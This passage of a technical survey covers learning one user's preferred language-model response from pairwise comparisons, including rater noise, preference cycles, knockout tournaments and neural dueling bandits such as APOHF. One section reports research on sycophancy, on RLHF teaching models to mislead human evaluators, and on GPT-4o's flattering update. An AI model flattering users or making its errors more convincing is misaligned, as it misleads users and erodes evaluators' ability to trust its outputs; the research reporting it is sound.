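Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some inconsistent answers do not measure an existing preference, even noisily. They found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges with a language model on a 100-point scale. In 136 of these cases (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, presumably because they had no view about it. Another rated a neutral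 answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues think that this person was forming a preference on the spot, and that the answer seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

These are ratings, so the figures do not carry over to comparisons, but the distinction does. People who ask about their own dinner probably have some preference, but they may form much of it while reading the responses. Someone might ask for "something spicy", see how many ingredients a curry takes, and realise they would rather have less washing-up. Their earlier choices then reflect a preference they no longer have, and allowing for random error does not correct for this.

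A developer with thousands of raters can average out one person's mistakes, but a program with one user has no other raters to draw on. It can't turn to someone more reliable, because nobody else knows what the user wants. If the user's answers are 80% reliable, two in ten will be wrong on average. Asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer would raise reliability to about 90% if the answers were independent, but it triples the number of questions, and a user who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it.

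### Reading the strength of a preference from response time

A choice alone does not show how strong the person's preference was. The program could let people record this with each choice. Participants in the ChatGPT study marked each preference as slight or strong, and they repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. This difference is in the expected direction, but with 75 comparisons it could be due to chance. The program could also estimate the strength of a preference from the time a person takes to answer, which requires no extra effort from them.

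Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, base their method on the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. A person accumulates evidence about two options. The running total starts at zero, wanders at random, and drifts towards the better option at a speed $v$ proportional to the difference in utility. When the total reaches $b$, the person chooses the first option; when it reaches $-b$, they choose the second. The chance of choosing the first option is

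$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a utility difference of $2bv$. The model also predicts the average time to decide:

$$E[T] = \frac{b\,\tanh(bv)}{v}$$

so strong preferences lead to faster answers.

Echenique and colleagues estimate the average utility across many anonymous people. Choices alone can mislead because a mild preference for one response and a strong preference for the other each count as one vote. Their estimator therefore weights each vote by response time, giving quicker answers more weight. They prove that the estimate approaches the true average as the number of people grows, even if each person answers only once and $b$ is unknown. They also tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and ten dollars later. The preferences it inferred were closer in direction to the participants' average than those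 inferred from choices alone, with a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of about 0.998 against 0.994.

For one user with ten questions, response times would add little information. With $b = 1$ and the dinner utilities, the model predicts an average of 0.98 time units to choose between curry and stew, and 0.76 between curry and roast, although the second preference is four times as strong. The time of a single decision with no preference either way has a standard deviation of 0.82, so one slow answer is very weak evidence that the person values the two options almost equally. The evidence is even weaker for text, because a long response takes longer to read whether or not the person likes it. In Hui and Berberich's study, reading took about 95% of the time. Response times look more useful for large collections of comparisons, where Echenique and colleagues propose to record them.

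### When choices go round in a circle

If each response has one utility, a person's preferences cannot form a *cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Utilities are numbers, and no number can be larger than a second, which is larger than a third, which is larger than the first. But people with perfectly sensible ways of choosing can end up in a cycle when each response is best in a different respect:

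| Response | Time | Cost | Flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fried noodles | 10 minutes | $3 | third |
| Prawn curry | 20 minutes | $6 | first |
| Lentil soup | 40 minutes | $2 | second |

Suppose the person picks whichever dish is better on two of the three criteria. Their choices then form a cycle, because the noodles beat the curry on time and cost, the curry beats the soup on time and flavour, and the soup beats the noodles on cost and flavour. If the person instead gave each dish points on each criterion and added them up, there would be no cycle, because the totals would be utilities. Whether cycles occur depends on how people combine criteria, and someone skimming two recipes may well go by whichever differences stand out.

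The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose the person makes each of these three choices with 80% probability. Each dish then wins one matchup and loses the other by the same margin, so the best fit gives all three the same utility. The model would therefore predict each choice with 50% probability instead of 80%.

Careless choices produce cycles too. Someone who decides each of the three comparisons by coin toss will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Someone whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the utilities given earlier for the curry, the stew and the pasta bake, will produce one 17% of the time. A program therefore can't determine from one cycle whether the person has no consistent ranking or just made a slip.

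Measured rates of inconsistency are low. Experts who judged paintings were each inconsistent on between 0.10% and 4.47% of triples. *Offline Evaluation via Human Preference Judgments* (Yan, 2022) cites a study of search results in which over 99% of triples were consistent. Hui and Berberich combined the choices of several crowd workers and found that 96% of triples were consistent. When ties were allowed, this dropped to 75%, and nearly all of the inconsistent triples involved a tie. A person may see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still notice one between A and C, because the two small differences add up.

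These figures probably understate the problem for response pools. Relevance to a search query is close to a single criterion, and most of the judgments about paintings concerned one named aspect, such as composition, whereas requests to language models often involve several aims. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) hypothesises that responses with different strengths, such as brevity or a particular style, form cycles, while general quality gives a consistent order. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), using a large collection of preference data, likewise attributes cycles to near-ties between answers in different styles and to subjective tasks, and also to groups of raters who disagree.

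Larger pools offer more chances for a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when at least three people's rankings vary at random, the chance that their majority choices contain no cycle shrinks exponentially with the number of responses, $n$. The proof splits the responses into separate groups of three, each with a fixed chance of forming a cycle. Real people's rankings are far from random, since nearly everyone dislikes certain responses, and a cycle among poor responses does not affect which one is best. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect cycles somewhere in a large pool, but not among the best responses.

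### What "best" means without a single utility

Research on dueling bandits defines the best option in several ways that do not require a utility. Let $p_{xy}$ be the chance that the person prefers response $x$ to response $y$, where both are in a pool of $K$ responses.

- A *Condorcet winner* beats every other response more than half the time: $p_{xy} > 1/2$ for every $y$.
- A *Copeland winner* beats the largest number of other responses in this sense.
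- A *Borda winner* has the highest average chance of beating another response, $\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y \neq x} p_{xy}$.

If utilities exist and a larger difference in utility always makes the choice more certain, the response with the highest utility is best under all three definitions. Otherwise the definitions can give different answers, even without a cycle. Suppose the person finds the curry and the soup easy to compare and picks the curry 95% of the time. The noodles are so different from both that the person is unsure, and picks the noodles over each of them 55% of the time.

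| Response | Beats | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Fried noodles | curry and soup | 55% |
| Prawn curry | soup | 70% |
| Lentil soup | neither | 25% |

The noodles are the Condorcet and Copeland winner, and the curry is the Borda winner. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair would also put the curry first, because it ranks responses by their total wins.

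For someone who is going to cook one of these dishes, the Condorcet winner seems the better answer, because they would not choose any other dish in the pool over it more than half the time. The Borda winner also depends on what else the model wrote. Ten more versions of the lentil soup would raise the curry's average to 91% and leave the noodles at 55%, even though the person's tastes had not changed. But the noodles win by so little that a program would need to ask many questions to establish that they win, and choosing the curry would be a small mistake.

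A Condorcet winner may not exist. In the earlier cycle, each dish beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three tie as Copeland winners. If all the choices are equally certain, the dishes also tie on the Borda count. More comparisons of the same dishes would not reveal a favourite, because there isn't one. Showing the person all three and asking what matters most tonight would be more useful.

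### Whether the preferred response is the better one

People's preferences partly follow features that have little to do with whether a response is correct, and length is the best documented of these. In the lawyers' experiment, the higher-quality responses were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues had some of the lawyers judge 300 further pairs in which the lower-quality response was longer. They estimate that length could account for about 66% of the amount by which the lawyers' original preference for higher quality exceeded chance. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a good response as much as being shorter hurts it. Some of the effect may be legitimate, since thorough legal work covers more points.

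Similar patterns appear when people judge responses to their own prompts. *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) analysed votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two anonymous models. Length had the largest effect of the stylistic features measured, and headings, lists and bold text had smaller effects. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that assertive wording distorts how many factual errors people think a text contains.

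A person's choice can also reflect whether a response agrees with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined a widely used set of human comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people chose. People also sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed a misconception to one that corrected it.

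Even careful readers can accept wrong answers if they have no means of checking them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were right. Training the model on human approval made its mistakes more convincing without making it better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 for computer programs.

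OpenAI ran into this on a large scale in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

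The case shows that users' approval can reward flattery, but because it involved training the model, it is not evidence about what happens when one person chooses among a fixed model's responses.

### When the user is the authority

Defenders of selection can reply that for many requests, the better response is the one the user prefers. If someone likes the curry better, it is the better dinner for them, and there is no further fact for them to get wrong. The same goes for the tone of a wedding speech or the amount of detail in a summary. Other judges are a poor substitute for the user. In the ChatGPT study, a language model given notes about the user's life predicted the user's strong preferences correctly only 59.6% of the time. People also preferred responses written without those notes to responses written under instructions to use them as much as possible, 49.3% to 34.6%.

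Selection also doesn't change the model, so a person who picks flattering responses doesn't make it more flattering to anyone else. That limits the harm, but it doesn't protect the person choosing. Suppose that 2% of a model's responses to a weak business plan are full of praise. Someone who takes a single response will rarely get one of these. A pool of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and a program that has learned what the user enjoys will look for it.

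A person can judge which of two responses is better in taste, tone and purpose, and in anything they can check before relying on it. Their choice is not a reliable guide when the quality of a response depends on facts they do not know, such as the dose of a medicine, the security of a program or the law on evictions. It is also unreliable when they ask for an honest opinion of their own work, because the response they enjoy most may be the least useful. They know why they asked, but they can easily forget it when comparing a response that praises their work with one that criticises it.

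Many requests involve both things the person can judge and things they cannot. Someone writing a letter to dispute a parking fine knows how angry it should sound, but probably does not know whether the regulation it cites exists. A program could check the citations first, remove the responses that get them wrong, and let the person choose among the rest. If it cannot check them, it could at least keep the factual content the same in every response and vary only the wording, so that the person's choice cannot favour a false claim over a true one.

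## Learning a score from comparisons

Showing a person every pair in a pool of 50 responses would take 1,225 comparisons. A program can use far fewer if it drops each response that loses, or if it uses each choice to predict what the person thinks of similar responses. Elimination works even when the responses have nothing in common, so it is a baseline for judging how much embeddings and scoring models help.

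### Knockout tournaments

In a knockout tournament, the program pairs the responses at random, shows each pair to the person, keeps the winners and repeats until one response remains. Every comparison eliminates one response, so a pool of 50 takes 49 comparisons, split into six rounds of 25, 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1. When a round starts with an odd number of responses, one of them skips that round.

If the person always picked the better response, the best one would be certain to win the tournament. If it instead wins each match with a probability of 75%, its chance of surviving six rounds is $0.75^6$, or 0.18. Using the majority of three votes per match raises its chance in each match to 84% and its chance of winning the tournament to 0.36, but requires 147 comparisons. Both 0.18 and 0.36 are probably too high for a real pool, because the responses that reach the later rounds tend to be good ones,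 which the best response beats less reliably. Adler, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Random Knockout Tournaments*, derive bounds on the best player's chance of winning when players differ in strength and matches follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Extra votes are cheap in the last rounds because few matches remain. A program could take one vote per match in the first round, three in the second, and so on up to eleven in the final. That needs 141 comparisons, slightly fewer than three votes throughout, and gives the best response a chance of 0.48. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, build an algorithm on this principle that also ends a match early once one side is clearly ahead. They accept any response that would beat the best one with a probability of at least $1/2-\varepsilon$. To find one with probability $1-\delta$, their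 algorithm needs a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $n$ is the size of the pool. The guarantee covers Bradley-Terry choices, and under their assumptions no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. For unrelated responses, then, a pool twice as large takes about twice as many comparisons.

Such tournaments suit a judge that can answer thousands of questions. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, use a language model to judge sampled answers to science and mathematics questions. Suppose a fraction $g$ of the answers a model writes are correct, and the judge picks a correct answer over a wrong one with probability $p$ on each of $K$ votes. They prove that a knockout among $N$ answers returns a wrong one with probability at most

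$$(1-g)^N + \lceil \log_2 N\rceil\, e^{-2K(p-1/2)^2}$$

Here $(1-g)^N$ is the chance that the pool contains no correct answer, and the rest bounds the chance that the judge eliminates the correct ones. In the example with 50 responses and $p = 0.75$, an exact calculation gives the best response a 96% chance of winning if every match has 21 votes, for a total of 1,029 comparisons. A language model can cast those votes in parallel, but a person would not answer the same question 21 times.

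Chen and colleagues also describe a league, which compares each response with several random opponents and picks the response with the highest win rate as an estimate of the Borda winner. One unlucky loss no longer eliminates a good response, but 50 responses with ten opponents each require 500 comparisons.

### How related responses save comparisons

In principle, six error-free answers are enough to single out one response among 50, because each answer can at best halve the number of candidates and $\log_2 50$ is 5.6. An answer that is right 75% of the time carries only 0.19 times as much information as an error-free one ($1 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 + 0.25\log_2 0.25$), so it would take at least about 30 such answers.

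A knockout needs far more comparisons than the theoretical minimum because each comparison eliminates only the loser. One comparison can eliminate half the candidates only if the responses are related, so that a choice between two of them also counts against many others. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) calculates the saving when comparisons are error-free. If any ranking of $n$ objects is possible, finding the right one takes on the order of $n\log n$ comparisons, and at least 215 for 50 objects. If the objects are points in a $d$-dimensional space, ranked by their distance from a reference point, on the order of $d\log n$ well-chosen comparisons are enough. If the pairs are chosen at random, almost all of this saving disappears, and nearly every pair has to be compared.

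The dinner example shows why the choice of pairs matters. The embedding has two numbers, quickness and heat, and the person's ranking depends only on the direction of the two weights, which is a point on a circle. For each pair of dishes, a line across the circle marks where the two swap places in the ranking. With 50 dishes, the 1,225 lines divide the circle into at most 2,450 arcs, each with its own ranking. The first comparison rules out half the circle. After that, the program can always pick the pair whose line falls nearest the middle of the remaining arc, so 12 error-free comparisons are enough to rank all 50 dishes. A random pair's line usually falls outside the remaining arc, in which case the earlier comparisons already determine the answer.

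Real embeddings have many more numbers, people make mistakes, and no weighted sum fits their tastes exactly. Practical methods therefore don't rule anything out permanently. They fit a scoring model to all the choices so far, estimate how uncertain each prediction is, and use the predictions and their uncertainty to pick the next pair to compare.

### How APOHF picks a pair

Lin and colleagues call their algorithm APOHF, for automated prompt optimisation with human feedback. The version that chooses among responses works as follows:

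1. The program joins the prompt and each response into one text and computes its embedding with MPNet, a pre-trained language model. Because the embedding includes the prompt, one scoring model can serve several prompts.
2. It trains a small neural network on all the choices so far to predict utility from the embedding.
3. It takes the response with the highest predicted utility as the first of the pair.
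4. As the second, it takes the response with the highest *upper confidence bound*, which is the predicted utility plus a bonus for uncertainty.
5. The person picks one of the two, and the program returns to step 2.
6. When the questions end, the program trains the network once more and returns the response with the highest predicted utility among those it has shown.

Write $h(x;\theta)$ for the utility that the network predicts for a response with embedding $x$, where $\theta$ is the list of the network's weights. In round $t$, training looks for the weights that minimise

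$$\begin{aligned}\ell_t(\theta) = -\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\Big[\,&y_s\ln\sigma\big(h(x_{s,1};\theta)-h(x_{s,2};\theta)\big)\\ &+(1-y_s)\ln\sigma\big(h(x_{s,2};\theta)-h(x_{s,1};\theta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2\end{aligned}$$

The sum runs over the earlier rounds $s$, in which the program showed $x_{s,1}$ and $x_{s,2}$. The value of $y_s$ is 1 if the person picked $x_{s,1}$ and 0 otherwise. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry formula, so each round contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the person's choice. A choice with an assigned probability of 88% adds 0.13 to the total, and one with 12% adds 2.1.

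The last term is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, with $\lambda = 0.1$. MPNet's standard embeddings have 768 numbers and the network has two layers of 32 units, so training must fit about 25,700 weights to at most 150 choices. Without the penalty, training could keep improving the fit to those choices by making the predicted differences larger.

The rule for the second response is

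$$x_{t,2} = \arg\max_{x}\; h(x;\theta_t) + \nu\,\big\lVert \nabla h(x;\theta_t)-\nabla h(x_{t,1};\theta_t)\big\rVert_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$$

where $\arg\max$ stands for the response in the pool that makes the expression largest, $\theta_t$ are the trained weights and $\nu$ sets the size of the bonus. The gradient $\nabla h(x;\theta_t)$ has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the prediction for $x$ changes as that weight changes. If two responses have similar gradients, training moves their predictions together, and the program is fairly sure of the difference between them. The matrix $V$ keeps a record of the differences that the person has already judged:

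$$V_{t-1} = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} d_s d_s^\top$$

Here $d_s$ is the difference between the gradients of the two responses shown in round $s$, computed with that round's weights, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The norm $\lVert z\rVert_{V^{-1}}$ is $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$, which is small if earlier comparisons tested differences like $z$ and large otherwise.

The rule is easiest to follow with a weighted sum in place of the network, because the gradient is then simply the embedding. Suppose that the person has answered one question in the dinner example, preferring the pasta bake to the roast. Those dishes differ only in quickness. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the fitted weights are 0.96 for quickness and 0 for heat, and with $\nu = 1$ the program gets these values:

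| Response | Predicted utility | Bonus relative to the curry | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry (1, 1) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Stew (0.5, 1) | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| Pasta bake (0.5, 0) | 0.48 | 3.27 | 3.75 |
| Roast (0, 0) | 0 | 3.59 | 3.59 |

The curry comes first and the pasta bake second. The stew has the same predicted utility as the pasta bake, but it differs from the curry only in quickness, which the first question already tested. The pasta bake also differs in heat, for which the program has no data. At $\nu = 2$ the roast would rank above the pasta bake, because it differs most from the curry. At $\nu = 0$ the formula would pick the curry again, and the person would have to compare it with itself.

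A cautious rule is to return only a response that the person has seen. An unseen response may have a higher predicted utility, but the highest prediction in a large pool is the most likely to be an overestimate.

### A test with GPT-2 as the user

For their test on responses, Lin and colleagues drew ten questions from a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant and had GPT-3.5 write 50 responses to each at temperature 1. The simulated user was a version of GPT-2, a small, older language model, fine-tuned on human preference data to score how helpful a response is. Each method ran for 150 rounds. After every round, its scoring model picked one response to each question, and the method's result was the average GPT-2 score of those ten responses.

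APOHF scored higher than random selection, a dueling bandit algorithm that uses a weighted sum, and double Thompson sampling, which was the best method in the earlier experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues. When Lin and colleagues kept the network but chose the pairs at random, the scores fell considerably, so much of the gain comes from how APOHF chooses pairs. Removing the uncertainty bonus also lowered the scores. Raising $\nu$ from 1 to 10 made little difference, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the first response always being the current favourite, no matter how exploratory the choice of the second is.

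Each round makes one comparison, cycling through the ten questions, so each question gets two comparisons in 20 rounds and 15 in the full 150. Lin and colleagues illustrate the speed of the method with the question "What is there to do in Atlantic City?" The response that APOHF rated best had a GPT-2 score of 82 at the start, 91 after 10 rounds and 180 after 20. Only two of those 20 comparisons were about Atlantic City. The other 18 trained the same network on other questions, so the improvement probably depends on preferences that carry over from one question to another.

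Length may be one of them. The first Atlantic City response is a 58-word paragraph, and the one after 20 rounds is a numbered list of about 175 words that covers many of the same activities in more detail. A network can learn to favour long lists from questions on any subject, and people often favour long responses too. But length doesn't explain everything. For a question about life insurance, the score rose from 46 to 101 after 10 rounds, while the response grew only from 55 words to 63. The new response adds that term insurance is usually cheaper, which helps someone choosing between the two kinds.

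GPT-2 is also an unusually convenient stand-in for a user. It scores responses to all ten questions by one standard, its utilities never change, and the simulated choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Since GPT-2 can score every response, best-of-N would find the highest-scoring of the 50 responses without any comparisons. The experiment measures how quickly APOHF can recover a known scoring function from choices alone, but a person's taste may not follow any such function.

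### How noisy the simulated choices were

The results also depend on how consistently the simulated user chooses. Lin and colleagues rescaled the utilities to a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, to keep the choices from being too noisy. The difference in utility between two random responses then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200}$, or 14.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user chooses the higher-utility response 99% of the time when the difference is 4.6, and about three quarters of random pairs differ by more than that.

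This simulated user picks the response with the higher utility in 96% of random pairs and would repeat its choice 94% of the time. In the study of people's own ChatGPT queries, participants repeated 68% of their choices after three days. The simulated user's utilities would need a standard deviation of about 1.3, instead of 10, to produce that repeat rate on random pairs.

The difference matters most at the end of the search, when the program must distinguish between good responses. Among 50 normally distributed utilities, the best exceeds the runner-up by 0.39 standard deviations on average. At that gap, the person prefers the best response 98% of the time if the standard deviation is 10, but only 63% of the time if it is 1.3.

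Lin and colleagues tested noisier users by shrinking the utilities. APOHF's lead narrowed as the noise increased, and with enough noise all the methods scored about the same. Its advantage over simpler methods is therefore well supported for users who almost never contradict themselves, but could be much smaller for people as inconsistent as the ChatGPT participants.

The scores of 82 and 180 for the Atlantic City responses must be on another scale. On a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 180 would be 18 standard deviations above the mean, which would never occur in a pool of 50. Entering these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula would wrongly suggest that the longer response is certain to win.

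### A version with a guarantee

Lin and colleagues justify their selection rule with an informal argument for the case where utility is a weighted sum. Verma and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, prove a guarantee for neural networks. They analyse two algorithms, and both choose the response with the highest predicted utility as the first in each pair.

NDB-UCB (for "neural dueling bandit") picks the second response by upper confidence bound, as APOHF does. The theoretical version computes the bonus from the gradients of the untrained network and sets its size by a formula. NDB-TS uses *Thompson sampling* instead of adding a bonus. For each response, it draws a number from a normal distribution whose mean is the response's predicted lead over the first one and whose standard deviation is the bonus, and it picks the response with the highest draw. An uncertain response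 gets a chance in proportion to how likely it is to be better. In the dinner example with $\nu = 1$, the pasta bake's distribution has a mean of −0.48 and a standard deviation of 3.27. The curry is the first response, so its draw is always zero, and it would be picked again 24% of the time. A program that asks only a few questions should therefore exclude the first response from the draw.

The guarantee rests on a theorem about the network's errors. Let $b_t(x,x')$ be the bonus for a pair of responses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every pair in every round satisfies

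$$\Big|\big[u(x)-u(x')\big]-\big[h(x;\theta_t)-h(x';\theta_t)\big]\Big| \le b_t(x,x') + 2\varepsilon_{m,t}$$

so the predicted difference in utility is off by at most the bonus plus a correction $\varepsilon_{m,t}$, which shrinks as the network's width $m$ grows. The width is the number of units in each layer. The theorem is about differences because comparisons never reveal utilities themselves.

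It follows that a pair can cause much regret only if the program was very uncertain about it. Leave out the correction, and write $b$ for the bonus of the pair shown. The best response $x^\star$ was also a candidate for second place, and its upper confidence bound was no higher than that of $x_{t,2}$. Combined with the theorem, this gives

$$u(x^\star)-u(x_{t,1}) \le h(x_{t,2};\theta_t)-h(x_{t,1};\theta_t)+b \le b$$

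where the last step holds because $x_{t,1}$ has the highest predicted utility. Applying the theorem to the pair itself gives $u(x_{t,1})-u(x_{t,2}) \le h(x_{t,1};\theta_t)-h(x_{t,2};\theta_t)+b$. Adding this to the first inequality cancels the predictions and leaves $u(x^\star)-u(x_{t,2}) \le 2b$. The regret of a round is the average of the two gaps, so it is at most $1.5b$. Each comparison also reduces the bonus for similar pairs, which keeps the bonuses from staying large.

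Summing over $T$ rounds, Verma and colleagues get the same bound for both algorithms. Without logarithms and a term for the complexity of the utility function, the total regret is of order

$$\kappa\,\tilde d\,\sqrt{T}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the range of utilities and $\tilde d$, the *effective dimension*, on how many ways the responses differ. If both stayed constant, the average regret per round would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

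### What the bound depends on

The effective dimension takes the place of the number of weights. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019), which introduced the upper-confidence-bound method for neural networks with ordinary numerical feedback, points out that a bound proportional to the number of weights would be worthless, since a network has far more weights than there are rounds. Verma and colleagues define

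$$\tilde d = \ln\det\left(\frac{1}{\kappa\lambda}H + I\right),\qquad H = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{i<j} z_{ij}(s)\,z_{ij}(s)^\top$$

where $z_{ij}(s)$ is the difference between the untrained network's gradients for responses $i$ and $j$ in round $s$. The logarithm of the determinant adds up one term for each independent direction in which responses differ, and directions with large differences count for more.

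The four dinners and a weighted sum give only two directions. If we use the embeddings as gradients and set $m$ and $\kappa\lambda$ to 1, $\tilde d$ is 6.1 after 10 rounds, 10.6 after 100 and 15.2 after 1,000. It grows logarithmically, while $\sqrt{T}$ rises from 3.2 to 31.6. This case is favourable because the bound guarantees vanishing regret per round only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, which Verma and colleagues have to assume.

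The assumption can fail. For ordinary neural bandits, Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, construct inputs and a reward function for which the corresponding bound grows in proportion to $T$, so it guarantees nothing. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) finds that such bounds are generally trivial when inputs have more than one dimension, unless the inputs are restricted further. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) calls the growth of the effective dimension a known issue. Comparisons make this problem worse, because $H$ sums over pairs of responses and Verma and colleagues expect their $\tilde d$ to be larger than the ordinary effective dimension.

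Ten prompts with 50 responses each allow at most 490 independent directions of difference. With a fixed set of pools like this, $\tilde d$ eventually grows only logarithmically, which avoids the worst case. But 490 is much larger than $\sqrt{150}$, which is about 12, and the user will have stopped answering well before the logarithmic growth begins.

The factor $\kappa$ comes from the flat ends of the Bradley-Terry curve. If a person picks one response 99.9% of the time, raising its utility further hardly changes their choices, so it is hard to infer the size of the utility difference from those choices. $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the curve over the possible utility differences. Verma and colleagues assume utilities between −1 and 1, for which $\kappa$ is at most 9.5. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) note in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that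 it can exceed 22,000 for utilities between −5 and 5. On the scale of Lin and colleagues' experiment, the best and worst of 50 responses differ by about 45, which makes $\kappa$ about $3\times10^{19}$. Scaling up the utilities made the simulated choices easier to learn from but also made the bound useless.

This mismatch is a weakness of the proof more than of the algorithm, because as the search goes on, the program mostly compares good responses with each other, where the curve is steep. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (Bae and Lee, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning for a related problem, in which the person says yes or no to one option at a time. One of its algorithms reduces the factor $\kappa$ to $\sqrt{\kappa}$, or from 22,000 to about 150, and a second removes the worst-case factor altogether.

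Ben Yahmed and colleagues obtain a similar result for comparisons. Their algorithm, GINOP, chooses both responses together by maximising the sum of their predicted utilities plus the uncertainty about the difference between them. With the values in the table above, it would also pair the curry with the pasta bake. In their bound, $\kappa$ multiplies only a term that grows more slowly than the rest, and they conclude that comparisons are as efficient to learn from as direct scores. This holds over many rounds, but in a short session the $\kappa$ term may still be the largest.

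Even with $\kappa = 9.5$, the bound by Verma and colleagues is of little use for short sessions. Because utilities lie between −1 and 1, regret cannot exceed 2 per round, whatever the program does. If we ignore constants, the bound is tighter than this limit at 150 rounds only if $\tilde d$ is below 2.6.

### Why the theory doesn't cover a small network

The proof treats the network as a weighted sum. When a network is extremely wide, training changes each weight so little that the gradients stay almost as they were at the start. Its predictions are then nearly a weighted sum of fixed features, namely the initial gradients, and the mathematics of weighted sums applies. This is the theory of the *neural tangent kernel*. The correction $\varepsilon_{m,t}$ in the confidence theorem covers what the approximation misses:

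$$\varepsilon_{m,t} = C\,m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\ln m}\;L^3\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{4/3}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers of weights and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Because of the exponent $-1/6$, halving the correction takes a network more than 64 times as wide. For a network like APOHF's, with 32 units per layer and three layers of weights, the formula gives about $22{,}000\,C$ after 150 rounds with $\lambda = 1$. Since no two utilities can differ by more than 2, the theorem then says nothing about the network's errors unless $C$ is tiny.

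Verma and colleagues require a width of order $T^{14}$, apart from other factors, to make the correction negligible. For 150 rounds, that is about $3\times10^{30}$ units. Oh, Park and Paik (2025), in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, lower the requirement to $T^6$, or about $10^{13}$ units, which is still far more than anyone could build for this purpose. They also compute the bonus from the gradients of the last layer alone, which saves much computation. They give less weight to comparisons that the network predicts to be close, because those choices are the noisiest.

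The algorithms in the experiments depart from the theory in other ways. Both groups use gradients from the trained network instead of the initial one, replace the penalty on changes to the weights with a penalty on the weights themselves, and set $\nu$ by hand. These are sensible choices for a small network, whose weights move a lot during training, but the proof requires the weights to barely move. The movement may even be why the network works, since it lets the network form features suited to the person's choices.

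### What the experiments add

No guarantee covers networks of a practical size, so the case for them rests on experiments. Verma and colleagues first tested networks 50 units wide on artificial problems with five options in each round. The utility was either the square or the cosine of a weighted sum. NDB-UCB and NDB-TS had lower regret than three methods that use a weighted sum directly, as expected, since no weighted sum can represent a square or a cosine. Some tastes do have this shape. For example, if heat is a single number, no weighted sum can represent the taste of a person who likes medium heat and dislikes both bland and very hot food. The experiments don't show how common such tastes are, or whether a longer embedding would let a weighted sum capture them.

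Their test on language model responses uses Lin and colleagues' set-up, with 50 ChatGPT responses to each prompt and a reward model as the simulated user. Both algorithms scored higher than their weighted-sum counterparts and random selection, and NDB-UCB scored highest. The score is the total reward of the responses shown, divided by the number of rounds, so it measures regret during the search and not the quality of a final choice. A program that kept showing two near-copies of a good response would score well but learn almost nothing about the rest of the pool.

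*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) uses the same kind of selection to choose which human comparisons to collect, then bounds how far the responses picked by the resulting model can fall short of the best ones. Its theory also requires a network whose width grows as a power of the number of comparisons.

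## Finding one user's preferred response in a few questions

APOHF and the algorithms of Verma and colleagues run until someone stops them. Pădurean and colleagues propose UserAlign, a method that starts with no data about the user and ends the session when no response in the pool could still beat the current leading response by more than a set margin.

### The favourite and the challenger

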